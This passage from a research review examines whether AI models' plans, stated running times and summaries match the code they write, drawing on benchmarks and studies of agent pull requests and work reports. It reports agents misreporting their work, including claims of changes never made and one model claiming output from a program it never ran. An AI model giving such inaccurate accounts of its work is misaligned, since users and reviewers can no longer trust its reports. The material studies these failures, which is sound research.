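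A successful prediction still wouldn't show that the model used the information. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that an outside probe may extract information that the rest of the model's computation can't. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter standard from research on rhyming, where a model seems to choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Under this standard, an internal signal counts as a plan only if it both predicts the word before the model writes it and changes the word when altered. For code, the second condition would mean altering the internal signal for "single row" and getting a program that builds a table.

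The last step would be to compare the signal with what the model says. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, propose a way to do this for questions that need two facts. A model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* is from might answer "Sweden" and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed it. Their method decodes the hidden states to check whether Bergman appears there too. They acknowledge that this can't capture the model's complete reasoning. A stated algorithm would be harder to check because it isn't a single name that the network has to look up.

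### Learning to write a routine and learning to describe it

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku adds one way and describes another because it learned the two skills through different processes. Training adjusted the network until its sums came out right, which produced the parallel paths. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and those describe carrying. This is an interpretation, since they examined the finished model and didn't follow either skill as it developed. A companion post from Anthropic compares this to how people don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

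For programming, the same idea is a hypothesis with little direct evidence. Code repositories contain many programs with hardly any explanation, while textbooks and lecture notes explain standard methods at length. A model could learn from repositories to write knapsack with a single row, and from textbooks to describe it as a two-dimensional table. Asked for both, it might give its most familiar program and its most familiar description, which could each be correct without matching.

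There are reasons to expect a smaller gap in programming than in addition. A model can imitate the accurate descriptions people have written of merge sort, but no textbook describes Haiku's way of adding. Models also learn from tutorials, which often print an explanation next to the program it explains. Experiments with edited plans suggest that when a model writes a plan first, the code can draw on it. Haiku wrote down no steps while adding, so its later explanation had none to draw on.

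A researcher could test the hypothesis by training two small models on the same programs, which all use a single row, and the same descriptions, which all mention a table. One model would also see some programs paired with descriptions that match them. If only the model trained without these pairs described tables while writing rows, separate learning would be a good explanation. If both models did, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a preference for the textbook answer even when the model has the information to give the right one.

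## Why stated running times go wrong

Anyone can check a stated running time by running the program, which makes it one of the easiest of a model's claims to test. It is also easy to get wrong. The following function, another constructed example, removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in order:

```python
def unique(items):
    seen = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
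            seen.append(x)
    return seen
```

This function takes O(n²) time when all the items are different, because `seen` is a list and Python searches a list item by item from the beginning. The program compares the first item with nothing, the second with one item, the third with two, and so on, for a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The function is easy to mislabel as O(n) because it has a single loop and `x not in seen` looks like one step.

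| Distinct items | Comparisons with a list | Lookups with a set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 100,000 |

At a hundred million comparisons a second, 100,000 distinct items would take about 50 seconds. Keeping a second copy of the items in a Python *set* avoids this delay. A set computes a number called a hash from each item and uses it to go almost directly to where the item would be, so each lookup takes about the same time however many items the set holds.

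Chambon and colleagues give nearly the same example in the documentation of BigO(Bench), their benchmark of running times. They point out that the expression `x in seen` is identical for a list and a set, and that the line that makes `seen` one or the other may be elsewhere in the program. O(n) is also a reasonable label for the set version. A model could therefore pair a familiar label with the wrong version of the code.

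### Common errors

Library calls and short pieces of syntax often hide a loop. In Python, `queue.pop(0)` removes the first item of a list and moves every other item forward by one place. Breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point, normally takes O(n + m) time for n points and m edges. If the program takes points off its queue with `pop(0)`, the running time becomes O(n² + m).

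Slicing also adds hidden work, because `items[:mid]` makes a copy. A binary search that calls itself on a slice of half the list copies n/2 items, then n/4, then n/8, for a total of almost n. It therefore takes O(n) time, even though binary search is the standard example of an O(log n) algorithm. Slicing doesn't change merge sort's O(n log n) running time, because merge sort already handles all n items at each of its log n levels.

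Reading the code can also make a program look slower than it is. Building a string one character at a time with `s += c` appears to copy the whole string at every step, which would take quadratic time. CPython, the standard version of Python, can usually extend the string in place, so the loop is linear. But if the loop also contains `t = s`, a second variable refers to the string, so CPython has to copy it at every step and the loop becomes quadratic.

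Some stated running times use the wrong variables. If a list has n items but only d different values, `unique` makes at most about n × d comparisons, so a million records with ten different values need at most about ten million. O(nd) is more informative than O(n²) here, although both are correct. For networks, the right variables depend on how the program stores the edges. If it uses a table with a row and a column for every point, a full search of a network with n points takes O(n²) time because the program has to read every row, even when there are few edges.

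In preliminary tests, Chambon and colleagues noticed that some models called a program's running time constant because the contest problem limited the input size. A program that never receives more than 300,000 items does have a fixed maximum running time, but by that reasoning almost every contest solution is O(1), and the label is useless for comparing them. The benchmark therefore prompts models to assume that inputs can be as large as possible.

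Another common error is to confuse the average case with the worst case. Looking up an item in a set takes constant time on average, but someone who knows how CPython computes hashes can choose integers that all collide in the hash table. Adding n of these integers can take O(n²) time, so the duplicate-removal program takes O(n) time only on average, even with a set. Similarly, quicksort takes O(n log n) time on average and O(n²) in the worst case.

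A model may also state an algorithm's textbook running time for a version that doesn't achieve it, as with the sliced binary search. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, takes O((n + m) log n) time with a binary heap and O(m + n log n) with a Fibonacci heap, a more elaborate way of keeping track of the nearest unvisited point. Python's standard library has a binary heap but no Fibonacci heap, so a short Python program will rarely achieve the second running time.

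### Measuring growth by running the program

BigO(Bench) contains 3,105 programming contest problems and about 1.19 million correct Python solutions written by people. Chambon and colleagues could not have experts label so many programs, so they labelled them with their measuring tool. The tool doesn't need to recognise the method a program uses, unlike the structural checkers that search code for an expected change.

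The tool starts with a program and one example of its input. Contest programs receive their input as a block of text, so a language model first writes a parser that splits it into parts, such as a number and a list. The tool then enlarges the parts, separately and together, up to about 3,000 times their original size.

The tool lengthens the input in several ways, because a program's running time can depend on the input's content as well as its length. If the tool lengthened the input to `unique` by repeating a single value, `seen` would never contain more than one item and the program would look linear. Adding new values would make it look quadratic. The tool bases its label on the fastest growth in running time it finds.

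At each size, the tool runs the program ten times and records its running time and peak memory. It normally keeps the shortest time, since other activity on the computer can only slow a program down. It then fits a curve for each candidate class, such as a·n, a·n log n or a·n², and chooses the class whose curve is closest to the measurements. It penalizes complicated classes so that it doesn't choose one for a tiny improvement in fit. It distinguishes n + m from n × m by comparing what happens when two parts of the input grow separately and together.

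Some running times are easier to tell apart by measurement than others. If n doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, a linear program takes twice as long, an n log n program 2.2 times as long, and a quadratic program 4 times as long. A measurement error of 10% could therefore make the n log n program look linear.

### How reliable the measurements are

The tool agreed with human labels on running time for 84% of 125 sampled programs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 90%. The tool may be right in some of the disagreements. For example, a person reading the string-building loop could call it quadratic, while the tool would correctly measure it as linear in CPython.

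Random variation explains part of the remaining error. When Chambon and colleagues ran the tool 20 times on each of about 10,000 human solutions, its time labels were 91.9% self-consistent. They also ran it three times on 12,800 programs written by the model Gemma 3 27B, and any two runs agreed on about 97% of them. Many disagreements were between neighbouring classes, including 114 between O(n) and O(n log n), and another 69 were between O(n) and O(n²).

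Testing on large inputs matters much more than repeating each measurement. With a single run at each size instead of ten, the tool still reproduced 96.6% of its published time labels. With ten runs but inputs limited to 32 times their original size, it reproduced only 44.4%. Someone who times a program on a few small inputs could therefore easily assign it the wrong complexity class.

More runs don't help if none of the inputs triggers the worst case. The tool tries only a limited number of ways to enlarge the input, and random integers will almost never produce the hash collisions that make a set slow. Its label is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case growth. The tool also picks from a fixed list of growth classes, so a program that grows in an unusual way gets the nearest class on the list.

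### Naming the running time of given code

In BigO(Bench)'s prediction task, a model reads a contest problem and a human solution and states the solution's complexity. The time-complexity test has 640 solutions to 311 problems. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, named the correct complexity class for 64.2% of them. Always answering O(n) would score 39.5%. Because the benchmark's labels are imperfect, a model that always agreed with the human experts would score only about 84%.

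The model did better on the fastest class of solution for each problem, with 75.4% correct. The test has about two classes per problem, so the model's score on the slower solutions must have been around 53%. We would expect this gap if the model sometimes gave slow code the running time of a better-known fast solution. But the fastest class is O(n) for most problems, so a general preference for answering O(n) could produce a similar gap.

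Models did much worse on memory. Always answering O(n) would score 45.4%, and only two of the 14 models beat that, with Qwen3 32B highest at 47.7%. The benchmark's rules may have contributed, since they count printed output as memory but not the original input, although the prompt explains this. In each of the 12 models whose errors Chambon and colleagues analysed, 41% to 60% of the wrong memory labels were exactly one class too low. A typical error is answering O(1) when memory use grows linearly, whereas the claim in the knapsack example overstated memory use.

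Asking models for a step-by-step analysis did not reliably help. Chambon and colleagues measured how often a model correctly labelled every class of solution to the same problem. With step-by-step analysis, the rate rose from 33.7% to 36.1% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell from 40.3% to 31.8% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They attribute QwQ's drop to overthinking.

The instructions could also explain some of the errors, because they told models to assume the worst possible inputs, including ones that cause hash collisions. A model that did so would correctly describe many programs that use sets as quadratic in the worst case, but the benchmark would mark it wrong because its tool had never run the programs on such inputs.

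### Asking for a particular running time

In the benchmark's generation task, the model is given a problem and a complexity class and must write a program that solves the problem in that class. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B succeeded in 29.2% of cases. Chambon and colleagues later sorted all the attempts by whether the program passed the tests and whether it had the requested class. The figures below are shares of all attempts, so they differ slightly from the benchmark's averaged scores.

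| Model | Works, requested class | Works, another class | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 33.2% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 28.8% | 41.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 10.4% | 12.9% | 76.8% |

The models that were better at programming failed mostly by writing working programs in the wrong running-time class. Such programs made up 70% of Nemotron-Ultra's failures but only 14% of Codestral's. Among working programs, however, the share in the wrong class was between 55% and 66% for all 12 models. The models may still have differed in how well they controlled running time, because the weaker ones solved mainly the easier problems.

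Models' success depended heavily on which complexity class the prompt asked for. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B succeeded in 46.5% of attempts when asked for the fastest known class, but in only 12.1% when asked for a slower one. When models failed to write a slower program, 61% to 94% of the failed attempts, depending on the model, were faster than requested, and at most 12% were slower. Chambon and colleagues point out that the models could often have met the request by adding an unnecessary sort to a fast solution.

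In one example, the task is to remove one of n segments on a number line so that the stretch shared by all the others is as long as possible. This stretch runs from the largest left end to the smallest right end. The prompt specified an O(n log n) program, and sorting the ends is one way to write it.

DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B wrote in its trace that there could be 300,000 segments, which ruled out O(n²), and that it needed an O(n log n) solution. Its plan was to go through the list from both directions, recording the largest left end and the smallest right end so far. This takes a fixed number of passes, so the plan is O(n). The program was correct, but the tool measured it as faster than O(n log n) and the benchmark counted it as a failure.

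The model seems to have treated the request as one for an upper bound, as many programmers would. An O(n) program is also formally O(n log n), since the notation gives only an upper bound. BigO(Bench) instead requires the tightest class, because otherwise a model could label every program O(n!) and never be wrong.

Given a human program that solved this problem by sorting the ends, the same model correctly labelled the running time as O(n log n). It also identified that the program searched a list for a particular segment, which takes O(n) time. That search happened only once, so the overall running time was still O(n log n), but `unique` does the same kind of search on every pass of the loop.

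### Failing a request and misdescribing a program

A model that writes an O(n) program when asked for O(n log n) has not followed the request, but it hasn't misdescribed its code. The generation prompt told models to output only code, so they made no final claim about its running time. If asked afterward about the segment program, the model might have correctly answered O(n). A model can also write the program the user wanted and state the wrong running time for it.

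The prediction task asks a model for a claim about code that a person wrote. The model's results on this task are also only weakly related to which programs it can write. Chambon and colleagues compared results on the prediction and writing tasks for each combination of problem and class. Within each of ten models, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

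A model can misstate a program's running time if it repeats the class requested in the prompt even when its code belongs to a different class. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B wrote working programs in 70.0% of attempts, but in 41.2% of attempts the working program was in the wrong class. If the model had copied the requested class into a comment each time, it would have mislabelled about 59% of its working programs. When the prompt asked for a slow class, most of these labels would have overstated the running time, which is less dangerous than calling a quadratic program linear.

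All these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o1-mini and Qwen3 32B. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at programming and may be much better at both tasks. The problems and solutions were also public before most of the tested models were released, so some models may have seen them in training.

### One name, two running times

More recent evidence comes from AlgoREval, the October 2026 benchmark in which Maveli and colleagues timed models' versions of Prim's algorithm. It has 599 problems based on 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. The 15 models tested are mostly small or from earlier years, so evidence on the strongest current models is still lacking.

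To estimate how running time grows, Maveli and colleagues fitted a power law:

T(n) ≈ c·nᵏ

If a program's running time grows as cnᵏ, where n is the input size, c is a constant and k is the growth exponent, doubling the input multiplies the running time by 2ᵏ. A linear-time program has k = 1 and a quadratic-time program has k = 2. The experiment covered ten graph algorithms, tested on eight random networks at each of five sizes. It included only the 93 combinations of model and algorithm that had already passed a correctness test.

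The measured growth mostly matched the textbook running times, which suggests that they would often describe a model's code for a famous algorithm fairly well. But the researchers accepted any exponent within 0.4 of the expected one, and that tolerance is too wide to detect an extra logarithmic factor. Between 500 and 8,000 points, for example, n log n grows roughly like n^1.13.

The difference between the versions of Prim's algorithm is still visible on networks with few edges, where the running time should grow with an exponent near 1 for the fast O(m log n) version and near 2 for the slow O(n²) version. The slow version is also correct, and a simple implementation of it can be a good choice when almost every pair of points has an edge. But a model that wrote it and added "Prim's algorithm, O(m log n)" would be giving the wrong running time for a correctly named algorithm.

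Maveli and colleagues also tested what happens when the name and the instructions disagree. They chose six less common graph tasks, such as finding the centre of a tree-shaped network, and gave each one its correct name, another algorithm's name, an invented name or no name. They also gave a description that was either correct or altered, for instance by changing one decision rule. They scored the programs against the real algorithm.

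Given a correct description, gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote a correct program 85–92% of the time, regardless of the name. When the name was correct but one rule in the description was altered, the rate fell to 13%, and a more severe alteration reduced it to 0%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 12–22% for correct descriptions and 4% for altered ones.

Maveli and colleagues conclude that the models followed the description even when it contradicted the name. That is probably right for gpt-oss-20B, but a low score shows only that a program didn't implement the real algorithm. Some programs could have followed neither the name nor the altered description. In one exception, gpt-oss-20B still got one of the six tasks right 75% of the time after a rule had changed.

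If code follows the detailed description in an answer, it may no longer match the algorithm the answer names, and a running time based on that name may be wrong too. Broad labels for techniques are even less informative, because two programs in the same category can have very different running times, as the list and set versions of `unique` would. Maveli and colleagues report match rates of 80.6% and 61.0% between expected and implemented techniques, but these rates come from existing benchmarks of short exercises and contest problems, not from AlgoREval. A judge model chose both the expected and the implemented technique from lists of 18 and 24 categories, so the rates don't measure whether a model's own plan matched its code.

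### A model's claims about its own code

A direct test would ask a model to write a program and state its running time, then measure the program. Guimaraes, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) did the first half in *Analyzing Prominent LLMs*. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and DeepSeek 150 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising interview questions. They asked each model to write solutions in Java and Python, then calculate the complexity in O( ) notation.

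One of the paper's research questions was how a problem's difficulty affects the accuracy of the models' complexity claims. Answering it requires knowing the correct complexity of each program. The paper describes its complexity labels in one place as derived from analysing the code and in another as "generated by the LLMs". It counts how many solutions fell into each class and ranks the classes from O(1) to O(n!), but it doesn't describe an independent set of labels or report how often the models were right.

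The ranking therefore seems to rest on the running times the models stated. Guimaraes and colleagues conclude from it that ChatGPT produced the solutions with the best time complexity, but a model that understated its running times would also have ranked well. Some of the counts are also puzzling as time complexity and would make more sense for memory. A table that the paper presents as time complexity puts 58 of ChatGPT's 100 solutions to easy problems in O(1), and it has no column for O(n log n), the usual class for programs that sort.

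The study measured speed by submitting the programs to LeetCode. On hard problems, ChatGPT's solutions took 48 milliseconds on average and Copilot's took 343. But a single running time on LeetCode's fixed tests doesn't show how the time grows with input size, so it can't confirm or refute a label such as O(n).

Running the BigO(Bench) tool on programs like these would supply the missing half of the test, at least for Python. The tool disagrees with human labels on about 16% of programs, so about that share of claims could appear wrong even if all were correct. Someone would have to read the disputed programs. Timing alone would probably catch an O(n) label on `unique`, which takes four times as long when a list of distinct items doubles in length. It would help much less if a model had labelled a linear program O(n log n).

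## Comments and summaries written after the code

A model can draw on the finished program when it writes a closing summary, unlike when it writes a plan. But the request and the plan are still in its input, so the summary may describe what was requested or planned instead of what the code does.

Suppose a model plans to solve 0/1 knapsack with a full table, then writes the correct one-row program, with a loop that runs downward. This constructed summary follows the plan:

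> The function fills a table dp[i][w], where row i covers the first i items, and returns the bottom-right entry. It takes O(nW) time and memory. Tracing back through the table gives the chosen items.

The stated return value and running time are correct, but the claims about the table, memory use and tracing back are false for a one-row program. A summary based on the code would mention the single row and explain why the loop runs downward.

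To find out whether the plan caused these errors, a researcher could ask the same model to summarize the finished program in a new conversation, without the plan. If the new summary describes a single row, the plan probably caused the errors. If it still describes a table, the model was probably repeating the textbook solution.

### Describing what the code should do

Models sometimes describe the textbook version of an algorithm when the code is different, even when the input contains no plan. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to explain programs in plain English. They then changed each program's behaviour slightly, asked again in a new session and checked whether the two explanations revealed the change. In one merge sort, they deleted a line that moves an index forward, but GPT-4 still wrote that the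 program incremented the index.

GPT-4's explanations revealed the change in 49.3% of 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, and GPT-5.2's did so in 85.3%. Some of the explanations that missed the change were accurate but too general to mention the altered line. GPT-5.2's score may also not predict how well it would describe a program with a harmless change of method, such as a one-row knapsack program, which contains no error to notice. The alterations in the test often broke a standard algorithm, and GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug" or "incorrect" in more than 48% of the explanations that revealed the change.

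Names and comments can also mislead a model. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, without changing what the programs did. The models' outputs often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false comments to programs and asked 17 models to predict the output. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average. Both studies used mostly older models, but they suggest that if a comment repeats an abandoned plan, a model that reads it later may copy the error into its summary.

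A comment can also be true at first and become false when someone edits the code. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 63.2% of 29,669 pull requests by coding agents changed code without changing any documentation. Many of those pull requests may not have needed new documentation, so the figure doesn't show how much documentation became wrong.

### Descriptions of pull requests

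A *pull request* proposes changes to a software project, with a title and description for the people who decide whether to merge them. AI agents now write many of these, so researchers have a large public collection of descriptions to compare with code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that matched the changes poorly.

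They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

"Scope" measures whether the description's length suits how much code changed. "Files" measures whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and "task" measures whether its wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. A description that scored below 0.61 counted as inconsistent. None of the three parts covers what the code does, so the knapsack summary above would probably pass.

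To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, with high agreement (κ = 0.892). About 74% of the descriptions that the score flagged were misaligned, but the score flagged only 55% of the misaligned descriptions. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of misaligned descriptions would be about 2.4%. It could be higher, because the researchers spread their sample across the range of scores, which may under-represent the high-scoring pull requests, where the missed cases are. The researchers also counted partly inaccurate descriptions as consistent.

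They then sorted 432 misaligned or partly misaligned descriptions into eight types. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Some descriptions of changes that were never made may have been written as plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that some agents posted a description before doing the work and never replaced it. Those descriptions would be false because they were never updated, not because a model had misread its finished code.

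Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests. Maintainers merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Inconsistent pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. However, an unfinished pull request is likely to have both an inaccurate description and a poor chance of acceptance, so the descriptions may not have caused the rejections.

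### Why similar text can still be false

Two other studies from January 2026 found that agents' descriptions fit their changes about as well as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They turned each description and its code changes into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists:

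cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With one embedding model, CodeBERT, the average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. Maintainers rejected 291 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests that Gong and colleagues found, so including only merged pull requests would leave out most of them.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) also looked at commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request. It compared each commit's message with one that another model had generated from the code. Agents' messages scored 0.72 and people's scored 0.68. For whole pull requests, people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for agents. The pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so a false claim that appears in both raises the score.

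Embedding similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing. "The loop runs downward" and "the loop runs upward" share almost all their words, but in a one-row knapsack program the loop's direction determines whether the answer is right. A single false sentence in a long, otherwise accurate description may also have little effect on its embedding. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

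Researchers find many more errors when they check claims one at a time. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with records of the agents' work and found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. One agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button.

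This rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% for pull requests. A whole report counts if it contains one bad claim, and a claim can count as unsupported even if it's true. Many of the claims also concern tests or other actions rather than the code.

A report can also describe an earlier version of the program. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the model had never run the final version.

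### Turning a description back into code

Another way to test a description is to have someone write a new program from it and see whether the two programs behave alike. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model do both steps. For a program x, the score is:

RTC(x) = E[sim(x̂, x)], where y ~ M(x) and x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y)

M is the model writing a description y of the program, and M⁻¹ is the model writing a new program x̂ from that description. E is the average over many attempts. sim measures whether the two programs behave alike, which here means 1 if the new program passes the original's tests and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers estimated the average from three descriptions, with one new program for each. If two of the three programs pass, the score is 2/3.

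A model may write the program without a useful description because the surrounding code makes the task obvious. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the second step with only the instruction "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score. On a set of Python exercises, DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 40.2%, and 30.4 percentage points of that depended on its descriptions. An older model, PaLM 2-S, scored 8.3%, and its descriptions gave no benefit.

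The round trip can expose a summary that gets the program's behaviour wrong. Suppose a model summarises the faulty knapsack program, whose loop runs upward, as using each item at most once. A new program written from that summary should be correct. With the light and heavy items, the two programs would give different answers at a capacity of 4 but the same answer at 5. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) points out that one input with different outputs proves that two programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs can't prove that they are.

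The same test would miss every error in the summary at the start of this section. A program written from that summary would fill a whole table but return the same values as the one-row program, so it would pass. To catch these errors, someone would also have to compare the two programs' structure or measure their time and memory use.

A round trip can fail even when the description is correct, because the model may make a mistake when turning the description back into code. In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two small coding models on basic Python problems. Given correct descriptions, the models wrote working programs 62.4% and 70.2% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote programs from the small models' own descriptions, 74.3% and 79.0% worked. The small models were apparently better at describing code than at writing it, so using them for both steps would have made their descriptions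 look worse than they were.

A stronger model can cause the opposite problem if it recognises the task and silently corrects a mistake in the description. Khatib and colleagues decided against the round trip because they often changed as little as one comparison sign, and errors in rewriting the program could have hidden whether the summary had captured the change.

A description can also pass by copying the code. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters and warned that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to copy the code.

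### Asking a model to check

A simpler method is to ask a model whether the description matches the code. Most studies of this method use requirements written before the code rather than summaries written after it, but the comparison is much the same.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave language models programs that were correct and asked whether each one met its requirement. On the HumanEval exercises, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the programs when it had to answer only yes or no, but 11.0% when it also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix.

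That study included no faulty programs, so it couldn't show whether the longer prompt also helped models catch real errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) added a faulty version of each program. The table shows its results on HumanEval when models gave only a verdict and when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
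|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The longer prompt made every model stricter. It raised the rate of wrong rejections on the other two problem sets as well, and usually lowered the rate of wrong acceptances. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. If 10 programs in 100 were faulty, GPT-4o with the longer prompt would reject all 10, along with about 66 of the 90 correct ones. Asking for an explanation without a fix had less consistent effects. On HumanEval, it led Mistral to wrongly reject fewer programs but wrongly accept more.

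The models' reasons for rejecting correct code were often weak. In 48.2% of 4,190 wrong rejections, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without an example to support it. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. Some explanations contradicted the verdict, and when GPT-4o's did, it had usually rejected a program that its explanation supported.

Running the code can correct many of these mistakes. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix. They overturned the model's rejection if only the original passed the tests, or if both passed and gave the same outputs. On HumanEval, this reduced wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on average. But the method relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has good tests can use them to check the original program without asking a model to review it.

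Another approach is to have the model describe the requirement and the code separately before comparing them. In the 2025 study, this raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs from 52.4% to 85.4% but made no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study included no faulty programs, so the prompt might just have made GPT-4o more lenient. Still, the method would suit a summary based on an abandoned plan, because the model would have to describe the code afresh before looking at the old summary.

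Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a current model, agents' reports and the records of the work behind them. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of those the researchers had identified, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. With a more detailed procedure that used the researchers' list of common errors, those figures rose to 87.0% and 90.9%. The researchers wrote both the list and the labels, so the model might score lower against another team's labels.

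These tests don't show how often a model would notice an error in its own summary without prompting. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its change "ensures tables exist" in a database, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The agent discovered this only after the user ran the program and reported the same errors as before.

Agents have similar difficulty with bugs. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models real programming tasks in which the original human solution had introduced a defect that someone later fixed. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without that defect. When the researchers told them about the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%. Popular code-review instructions didn't help, which suggests that asking a model generally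 to check its work may help less than asking about a specific claim.

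## How training affects agreement between words and code

Many coding models learn partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes functional correctness as the reward shared by methods that turn written requests into programs. If z is the plan and c is the program, the simplest version is:

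R(z, c) = pass(c)

Here pass(c) is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The plan doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an inaccurate plan costs nothing unless it also makes the code fail. A reward with a consistency term could look like this:

R(z, c) = pass(c) × (1 + λ × agree(z, c))

The new term agree(z, c) is 1 if the program implements the plan and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much agreement is worth. Suppose a model writes four answers to the knapsack request, and λ is 0.5:

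| Plan | Program | Tests only | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table, correct | 1 | 1.5 |
| Single row | Single row, correct | 1 | 1.5 |
| Table | Single row, correct | 1 | 1 |
| Single row | Single row, upward loop | 0 | 0 |

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. When the reward comes only from tests, the average is 0.75, so training reinforces the third answer and its false plan as much as it reinforces the first two answers. Adding the consistency term raises the average to 1, and training no longer reinforces the third answer.

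If the reward added the two terms instead of multiplying by pass(c), a model that couldn't solve a problem could still earn λ by planning to return 0 and then writing a program that returns 0.

Training a model to pass tests indirectly discourages bad plans when the code depends on the plan, because a bad plan often leads to a failing program. It has no such effect on a closing summary, which the model writes too late to affect the code.

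### Training on right answers alone

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what a reward for right answers does to reasoning traces. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematical task, not on writing programs. To measure how much an answer depended on its trace, they cut the trace off after each token and made the model answer immediately:

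CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. A score near 0 means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.

For Qwen2.5-3B, this score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second score, which measures whether another model can work out the answer from the trace alone, fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces became short, vague outlines.

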